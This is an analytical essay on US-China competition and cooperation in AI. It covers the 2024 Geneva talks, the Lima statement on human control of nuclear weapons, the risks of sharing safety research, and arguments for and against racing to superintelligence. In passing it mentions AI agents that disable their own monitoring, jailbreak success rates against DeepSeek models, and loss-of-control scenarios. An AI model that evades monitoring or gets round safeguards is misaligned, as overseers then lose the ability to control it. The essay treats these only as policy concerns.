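Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their experts should talk, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over Washington's policies, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The White House complained about misuse of AI, including by China, in its summary of the meeting, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China protested against American restrictions in its own summary, which Geopolitechs translated. The two sides agreed on little except that AI brought both opportunities and risks. More than two years passed without another official conversation, a gap that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

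The usual explanation for why the meeting went badly is that the wrong people attended. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

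The first explanation seems a little too simple, because the official lists of participants show that China's delegation included technical agencies, among them its science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator. The clash of agendas seems more important. China wanted to talk about chips, which Washington had ruled out in advance, and better engineers would not have resolved that disagreement.

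When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they made one specific statement, which "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never said this before, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes. Xi also criticised American export controls at the meeting.

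Neither Biden nor Xi gave anything up when they agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI, and he called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement set up no checks or penalties, and it did not cover AI that detects missiles, chooses targets or advises the person who decides. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still make the decision, but might have little control over it. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the White House text contains no such promise.

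Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes two proposals for strengthening the understanding. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, would add a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar, wants each state to be able to demonstrate that its human control is real, because the human in such systems often does little more than approve the machine's recommendations.

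MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a useful model because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government kept humans in charge for its own reasons and merely chose a good moment to say so. That makes the understanding robust, since neither side gains by breaking it, but it also means the statement probably changed very little.

### Four ways in which cooperation could backfire

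Joint statements are easy partly because nobody has to hand anything over. Practical work, such as testing models together, means showing a rival something. Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical safety work states like the United States and China could share, and they identify four dangers:

- **Raising the frontier.** Joint research could make the most advanced AI more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.
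- **Helping the rival catch up.** The weaker side could learn techniques that the stronger side already has.
- **Revealing other secrets.** To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a power grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
- **Allowing sabotage.** A dishonest partner could hide a back door in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these dangers:

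| Area | Raises the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a company used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
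| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because the partners only write down what both already know. Verification is nearly as suitable because an inspector checks a claim that somebody has already made. If a company declares how much computing power it used to train a model, the inspector can check the figure without learning how to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution.

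The inspector may still notice a data centre's security arrangements, a milder form of the problem that American inspectors posed for Stalin. An engineer who helps to design the checking device could also build in a flaw that lets one country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Infrastructure is the worst candidate for sharing because it has so many uses. A shared cluster of computers can train a harmful model as easily as it can test a safe one, although the partners might notice.

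### One area that passes and one that fails

The two countries could agree that a company must file a report whenever an AI agent disables its own monitoring, and on what the report should contain. Writing the rule would take no new research, so it would not advance the frontier or help either side catch up. Each government could keep its own companies' reports, and neither side would have to share secrets or give the other access to its systems. A government might try to shape the definition to favour its own companies, as Bucknall and colleagues say China has done with some technical standards, but they regard that as the exception.

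Shared definitions would have a modest benefit. If a Chinese official telephoned to report an "incident", the American who answered would know what the word meant. Liu Chong of CICIR wants the two countries to agree on this kind of definition. The United States might also learn from China, because all three of the AI regulations that China had by January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

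A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to share. The testers need questions that separate textbook biology from dangerous know-how, along with the correct answers. Anyone who obtained the test would therefore have a guide to the steps where amateurs usually fail.

The testers also need the best methods for drawing out all of a model's abilities, and those methods can improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A government that wanted a model to help it make weapons could also use the test scores to measure its progress. If the two countries ran the test together, each might gain privileged access to the other's model.

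In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share how they look for AI dangers but not what they find. In one kind of experiment, people with different amounts of training attempt a task in a secure laboratory, and researchers measure whether AI helps them do it faster or more accurately than published literature alone would. Knight and Singer think American and Chinese experts could compare laboratory security and discuss which harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones. Each side would withhold the biological details and its methods for drawing out a model's knowledge. The same approach would let them discuss filters that block harmful requests, but not techniques that require access to a model's inner workings.

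The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area for others to study. This is a serious gap, since protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, and two governments that insisted on no risk at all would share only what both already knew. The apparent agreement between the two proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Singer helped write both. Saad Siddiqui, one of two lead authors on the ratings paper, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues.

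### Does safety research help the rival compete?

RAND makes the most forceful case for caution. Many safety techniques give developers more control over a model, which is useful whatever their goals. Training on human ratings can teach a model to respect democratic values or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

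RAND also warns that safer technology can tempt states to deploy it sooner, an effect Stafford and colleagues found in their model. If Chinese AI became more reliable, the Chinese military would have more reason to use it, even if it was still not reliable enough. American officials similarly feared that if they shared nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan, it would keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would discover most of these techniques anyway. But a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress became much faster.

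In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that some safety techniques are worth sharing even if they also make a rival's models more capable. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it, Sheehan argues.

Some invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and China 20%, and either would lose control of it one time in ten. The total chance of losing control is then 10%, and the chance that China dominates with a system it controls is 18%. Now the United States shares a technique that it already uses, and China's risk of losing control falls by a quarter:

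- If the technique has no other effect, catastrophe becomes half a percentage point less likely and Chinese domination half a point more likely. Anyone who thinks domination is the lesser evil should share it.
- If it also raises China's chance of being first by 0.2 points, sharing is right only for someone who considers domination less than about 74% as bad as catastrophe.
- If it raises China's chance by a full point, the threshold falls to about 37%.

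So even a small competitive side effect can outweigh a large gain in safety. Sheehan's ratio of 25 to 2 can't show which matters more, because nobody knows how much a 2% gain in capability would change the odds of winning. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. RAND would start with non-technical subjects such as risk management. Sheehan would also include testing methods, but would discuss them only in general terms if the details proved too sensitive.

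Some evidence suggests that Chinese safeguards need the help. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which DeepSeek's models gave harmful responses 94% of the time when testers used common tricks for getting round safeguards, while comparable American models did so 8% of the time. Anyone can use such a model against targets in either country. But the gap may exist because DeepSeek cared less about blocking harmful requests than about releasing a good model quickly, in which case explaining American techniques to its engineers would not help much.

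### Talks between experts

The risk of leaks also depends on who is talking. In unofficial, or "Track II", dialogues, academics and former officials test ideas that their governments can later adopt or disown. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026. David Edelman, an American participant, says in *From Geneva* that mutual interest rather than mutual trust sustains it.

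Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the participants also stressed human control of nuclear decisions. The Lima statement could still have come about without them.

Kahl's proposals in Sisson's collection would extend the dialogue to military practice. The two armed forces would exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents on their procedures, but not code. They would warn each other before exercises with drone swarms and promise not to fake each other's messages on crisis lines. Kahl avoids measures that need close inspection, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a drone carries AI, and letting a rival look inside could expose the drone's weaknesses.

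Such work often fails to reach the officials who make policy. China Focus observes that the American experts who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on competition with China work in largely separate professional circles. Knight and Singer therefore propose including researchers close to government, such as those at Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which tested 18 models for extreme risks in 2025. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and safe venues in third countries for researchers who fear that attending could make later travel harder.

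Knight and Singer offer gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to those of other countries. The case is encouraging, but China lost no military or economic power by banning gene-edited babies.

The dispute that spoiled the Geneva talks continues. Singer and Sheehan reject any trade of chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the new official dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026. Xiao, by contrast, asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. Sheehan argues that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This is probably true of research, which needs curiosity and effort, but a reluctant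 government can still report accidents.

Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two share what they learn. This requires neither trust nor a treaty, and it could reduce accidents and misuse in both countries. Sheehan admits that it may not be enough. If careful testing takes an extra three months, each government still has to decide alone whether it can accept the delay.

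## From 2024: the case for staying ahead of China

A three-month delay could do far more harm to a country that is two months ahead in AI than to one that is two years ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner bases his case for an American lead on this difference in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He shares many of his opponents' fears. He thinks that superintelligence may be hard to control, that rogue states could use it to design new weapons, and that the world got through the Cold War partly by luck. But he concludes that the main hope, and perhaps the only one, is for an alliance of democracies to stay well ahead.

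In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition.

The US government's advisers soon went further. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the commission as well respected in Washington. According to the news site MeriTalk, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its top priority rating, and defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds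 at every task". Such systems would be very hard for humans to supervise.

In July 2025 President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance in his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan itself has a more commercial aim. It predicts, in lines that Asia Times quotes, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest without building superintelligence, so the plan's supporters need not accept Aschenbrenner's view of what is at stake.

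### What a lead of a year or two could mean in war

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead, such as guided bombs and better sensors. He argues that if superintelligent systems could do decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive.

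But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even these. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. Rendall and colleagues note that James Fearon disagrees because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others think spies would soon erase any advantage.

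Nobody can test these predictions. If Fearon is right, a country could come second and still deter an attack, so it has much less reason to take big risks to come first. But a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a very strong reason to attack while it still can, if Aschenbrenner is right. In a footnote, he expects a big incentive to disable the enemy's data centres before its lead becomes permanent.

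### A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow

Defeat is also frightening because it might be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner describes a ruler with millions of obedient robots, AI systems that watch every citizen for dissent, and nearly perfect lie detectors. Such a ruler would not have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also argues that the need for human enforcers has limited repression until now, and that AI could remove that limit.

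Aschenbrenner bases this argument on free societies' ability to notice and correct their mistakes, not on the superiority of American values. He says he does not know what the right values are. This is the best reason for treating Chinese domination as almost as bad as extinction, because a mistake that nobody can ever correct, like extinction, deprives humanity of most of its future.

But the argument applies to any government with that much power, as Katzke and Futerman point out. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone who had it would struggle to resist using it. He hopes the American constitution would be enough of a restraint. But the constitution divides power among people who can refuse to cooperate, and obedient machines would weaken that protection in the United States too.

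An American lead would also do little to prevent a permanent dictatorship inside China. A government that reached superintelligence two years late could still use it against its own citizens, and Anthropic says that the Chinese authorities already use AI to censor speech and repress minorities. The lead would mainly protect other countries, though Amodei hopes that democracies could also use better AI to get information past censors and to give dissidents an AI adviser as skilled as the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

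Chinese leaders would naturally read that as a plan to overthrow them. If they expect to lose power if the United States wins, they will see losing the race as nearly as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. That belief makes competitors reckless in almost all the models of an AI race.

### How much safety work a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might have to stop for six months during the most dangerous period to make sure their systems are safe. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

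Estimates of the American lead are rough. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), judged that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Amodei considered it similar to OpenAI's work. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells some of those systems and wants tighter export controls.

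Models that anyone can download are an unreliable guide to the gap between American and Chinese AI. The Hoover Institution (2024) warned that Americans were complacent about their lead, partly because the best downloadable model might already be Chinese. That model had beaten one from Meta, but the leading American companies mostly don't offer their best models for download. By 2026 Chinese companies seemed to be doing the same, according to Anthropic, so comparing a downloadable Chinese model with the best American product may overstate the gap. Such a comparison also omits models that American companies have built but not yet released, which makes the gap look narrower than it is.

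If the lead is six months, China keeps working at full speed and nobody steals anything, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead. Slowing down would use it up more gradually but allow no more safety work. If American companies moved half their effort to safety and advanced at half speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last a year. Half of that year's effort is again six months of safety work. If they moved a quarter of their effort, the lead would last two years and the total would be the same. On these assumptions, the amount of safety work a lead allows is equal to the length of the lead.

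No government would plan to spend all of it. If it kept back two months, the lead that Aschenbrenner considers too short for any safety margin, the sums would look like this:

| Size of the lead | Left to spend on safety | Enough for a six-month pause? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (reasoning models, January 2025) | 2 months | No |
| 6 months (if that is what "several" meant in May 2026) | 4 months | No |
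| 7 to 10 months (DeepSeek's V3, January 2025) | 5 to 8 months | Only if the lead is at least 8 months |
| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic's aim for 2028) | 10 to 22 months | Yes |

The real figures could be better or worse than these. Anthropic says that Chinese companies keep up partly by "distillation", training their own models on the answers of American ones. If so, Chinese progress would also slow when American companies stopped releasing better models, and a pause would shorten the American lead by less than the table suggests. But Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal a finished model, in which case a lead of any length could disappear in a day.

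Perhaps no lead would be long enough. The physicist Max Tegmark, who answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and is willing to wait another couple of decades. Even two years would be far too short if he is right about how long the work could take, but the American lead might already be useful if a few months of tests on a nearly finished system would be enough. Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on how much time the work needs, which nobody knows.

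Somebody would also have to decide to use the lead to slow down, and only the government could make all the American companies wait. In February 2025, when members of the commission were promoting their AGI programme, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) observed that the administration and Congress wanted to beat China but did not intend to regulate the industry much.

By September 2026 Washington still had not committed to slowing down at any point, and Trump had just rejected a call from Amodei and other company heads to do so. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that an order Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models. But that same month, the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It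 had to use export control law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI.

The ban is a small example of a government giving up speed for safety. It shows that officials will act on a specific danger they can understand. They might be less willing to slow down for months over a danger nobody can demonstrate while China catches up. Amodei has proposed a law that would make such decisions less dependent on the mood in the White House. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and governments to be able to block any that pose an unacceptable risk, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026).

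Aschenbrenner's plan needed a much more disciplined government than the one that emerged. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, export controls became looser than Aschenbrenner had expected. Even in the good outcome that Anthropic describes for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, so nobody has yet begun to use it up.

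### If only one side holds back

Amodei's argument against restraint is mainly about chips. In January 2025 he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could also get millions of chips, he did not expect a stable balance. He thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and combine AI with its huge industrial base, and might then take the lead in everything.

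Aschenbrenner adds that China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. He admits that China was not yet making an all-out effort in 2024 but thinks the United States should assume it will. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such warnings help create the dangerous world they describe. They may, but an American government that ignored them would still be in trouble if they proved right.

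Aschenbrenner calls the idea that both sides will hold back "fanciful". He argues that the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each would still have thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained very little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government that secretly breaks an agreement could gain everything. He also expects that by the time leaders take the danger seriously, they will understand what they could gain as well. This is a strong objection to the common-threat view, because it explains how two frightened governments could both keep racing.

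In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from China's progress. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, for example, running is better than cancelling only if the chance of winning is above five in six, and two equal runners each have a one-in-two chance.

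They accept that the comparison works less well if AI systems speed up their own improvement. Each step ahead would then be worth more than the last, and a country with a big lead would have good reason to keep going. So their argument is about a close race. Aschenbrenner's objection is also strongest in a close race, because a short burst of cheating could then change the winner. Both could be right, in which case a close race would give the two governments the most reason to want an agreement and the least reason to trust it.

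Goldstein and Salib suggest that the two countries run a joint laboratory at the frontier of AI, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. Each country would then only need to check that nobody had a better system, and Goldstein and Salib think building one would take a data centre too large to hide. But the laboratory would give both governments the advanced techniques that most experts on cooperation don't want them to share.

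Tegmark proposes restraint that does not depend on trust. He would let companies sell any AI tool they can control, but would hold back AGI until its makers could quantify the chance of failure, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. Countries set safety standards for medicines to protect their own people, without waiting for their rivals, and he thinks they could do the same for AI. This makes sense for a government that agrees with him that the race is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. But a government that thinks China might be able to control its AGI would expect these standards to make it lose the race.

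### Whether strength helps in bargaining

Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Amodei expects the democratic coalition to attract more and more countries, until its remaining adversaries do better by joining than by competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point in June 2026, when he told an audience in New York that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

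The nuclear precedent only partly supports this. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both point to the American offer of civilian nuclear technology, which helped persuade many countries not to build bombs. But those were weaker states. The Soviet Union rejected American terms in 1946, when it had no bomb, and accepted limits on its own arsenal in 1972, when it had largely caught up.

Bessent's explanation also fits the recent record poorly. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved almost nothing. According to Xiaomeng Lu, Beijing became more interested in AI's dangers as Chinese companies caught up.

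Aschenbrenner's timing is also a problem, because the United States would promise China non-interference once an American victory was certain. By then the United States might be able to disarm China, and China would have no way to hold a later president to the promise. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have reason to bargain earlier, or to attack. Aschenbrenner hopes that the offer would prevent a last-minute attack, but it would come when Chinese leaders had the least reason to believe it.

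A smaller lead may be more useful in negotiations, because the leader still has technology worth sharing and the other side can still protect itself if the leader breaks its word. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model of a technology-sharing pact, when the prize is large, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is moderate.

### Would faster progress calm the two powers?

Some scholars see a possible benefit in speed itself. Rendall and colleagues mention the idea that AGI could reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding, because it might be less prone than human officials to emotion and error. They cite, among others, Sarah Kreps's *Racing toward clarity*, from a 2025 RAND collection. AGI might also help governments monitor arms agreements. If the danger is greatest while nobody knows which country will end up stronger, getting through that period quickly could leave less time for something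 to go wrong.

Rendall and colleagues worry more about what would happen during those years. AI capabilities are hard to count, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's networks. The two governments could then go to war because both expected to win. Even if AGI eventually makes governments wiser, a system that took five years longer to build would provide the same benefit.

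### If the danger is small

Many supporters of competition do not accept that AI poses a serious common threat. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls the risks overblown, as Garekar reports. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspects that the big companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also argues that the big companies don't need the government to make them careful, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

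Sacks has a point about ordinary harm, since the threat of damages does make companies careful. That threat works less well for a catastrophe. In the worst case, there might be nobody left to sue. Even in a lesser one, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so its shareholders have no more to fear from a disaster ten times larger than from one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Huang's view matters more to the argument, because a great deal depends on the size of the risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders either build superintelligence or hold back and accept a 20% chance that China builds it. Assume again that whoever builds it runs the same risk of losing control. The answer then changes as follows:

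| Chance that the builder loses control | Holding back is better if Chinese domination is |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than 4% as bad as a catastrophe for all |
| 5% | less than 21% as bad |
| 10% | less than 44% as bad |
| 20% | less than 100% as bad |

People who agree completely about China can therefore still disagree about racing if they estimate the risk differently. Someone who fears Chinese domination and puts the risk at 1% should build, while someone who puts it above 20% should hold back, even if the two outcomes are equally bad.

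However, sceptics cannot simply assume both that the risk is low and that the prize is high. If they think AI is an ordinary technology, they should also expect a Chinese lead in it to be an ordinary setback, such as lost exports. That could easily be less than 4% as bad as a catastrophe for all humanity, in which case avoiding it would not justify even a 1% risk of such a catastrophe. Full-speed competition over markets is justified only if the risk is close to zero, and the evidence about AI behaviour is too weak to establish that. A sceptic could reply that other industries don't have to prove this before they compete. That is true, but few of them have leaders who warn that their products might kill everyone.

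### Slowing China and speeding up at home

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote. People often mention these two policies together, but they affect safety differently. Although both can lengthen the American lead, only faster work at home leaves American engineers less time to check their own systems. Someone can therefore consistently support export controls and oppose a race.

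The controls have had some success in limiting China's computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide purchases worth $1 billion but not $10 billion or $100 billion. Since then, American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

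If the lead was six months in mid-2026, Anthropic's aim of a 12-to-24-month lead by mid-2028 would require China to advance at between a quarter and three-quarters of the American pace for two years. Slower Chinese progress would also let the United States be cautious without losing as much of its lead. If China advanced at half the American pace, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by three months instead of six. This is probably the best safety argument for the controls, and it applies only if the United States is prepared to pause.

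Export controls may still make a race more likely. *The Cairo Review* warns that American policymakers' habit of treating AI as a zero-sum contest raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China has also responded to the controls by giving its own chipmakers more money. The controls therefore gain time for safety only if they slow China more than they provoke it to speed up, and governments have to judge this without knowing how hard China would have tried otherwise.

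## From late 2024: the case that a race defeats its own purpose

Any plan to stay ahead of China assumes that the winner will be able to benefit from winning. In November 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accepted the main assumptions behind such a programme but argued that the race would still be a mistake, even for a country that cared only about its own survival.

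### One assumption, three dangers

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act sensibly to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman point out that the first assumption requires a very sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with programmes of their own. The leap would also have to neutralise nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy an enemy's cities isn't at that enemy's mercy.

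They then describe three successive dangers for an American programme. While the Americans are building the system, China may attack to stop them. Once the system works, its makers may lose control of it. If they keep control, the few people in charge may use it to take over the United States. A country with a 90% chance of surviving each danger would have a 73% chance of surviving all three.

The danger of war follows from what Chinese leaders would have to believe. If a finished American system would leave them defenceless, they have to act before the Americans finish it. They would not need to start an all-out nuclear war. They might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States would rather accept the loss than risk its cities. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running a serious risk of this:

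- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its programme. Its electricity use, building work, chip orders and recruitment would probably give it away.
- China expects to win. It may then hold its fire, but only because the race is so close that neither side can spare any time for safety.

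Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal American AI work, China keeps up and the race gives the United States no lead. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. In 2025 theft looked more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level computer security scale, where only the top level would keep out the best-funded state hackers.

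The argument about war assumes that the same belief would make one government race and the other attack, but attacking takes far more conviction. A leader who sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence will overturn the balance of power might well pay for a large AI programme, but would hardly bomb a nuclear-armed country on those odds. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over what looks like harmless computing. Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction. They expect the danger of war to grow if one side's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

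Timing also complicates a preventive attack. China would need some warning, but a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, and the more sudden the leap, the less warning China would get. It could attack the data centres while the Americans were still building them, but its leaders would then be least sure what the buildings were for. Preventive war therefore seems a serious possibility near the end of a close race and much less likely at the start.

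A war could also start without anyone believing in a decisive advantage. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other too fast for people to step in, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Competition makes this more likely because a military that waits for human decisions falls behind one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues worry particularly about weaker nuclear states, which may be tempted to automate their retaliation if they are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

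### Would superintelligence cancel out nuclear weapons?

James Fearon, in the same Perry World House collection, thinks even a superintelligent system would be very unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman, like the advocates of racing, assume otherwise.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars between great powers before the bomb to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If AI made the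 American economy ten times larger, the United States still could not safely invade North Korea, let alone China.

To escape this, a state would need to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every weapon that survived. Fearon doubts that a state could be confident of doing either. The attacker must find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores and hit them all at about the same time, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. If the enemy has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time. At 99.9% per weapon, it still fails nearly one time in five.

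The defender can also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or keeping missile submarines in a large lake that enemy submarine hunters cannot reach. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Someone could object that a superintelligence would find those too, but Fearon thinks that anyone who assumes it has unlimited powers cannot say anything useful about policy.

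He adds that if AI did bring such godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. That is close to Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, though he doubts their premise. If he is right that AI won't bring such powers, the danger of a preventive war largely goes away, but so does the main military reason for racing. Advocates of a race therefore can't use his argument to dismiss the danger of war while still warning of defeat.

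There are still good reasons not to rely completely on Fearon's argument. Countermeasures take years to build, and Fearon says their speed would depend on politics and organisation. If AI improved within months, a country might be exposed until it had built them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. They also warn that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his argument makes losing the race less frightening without addressing the danger those systems could pose to the winner.

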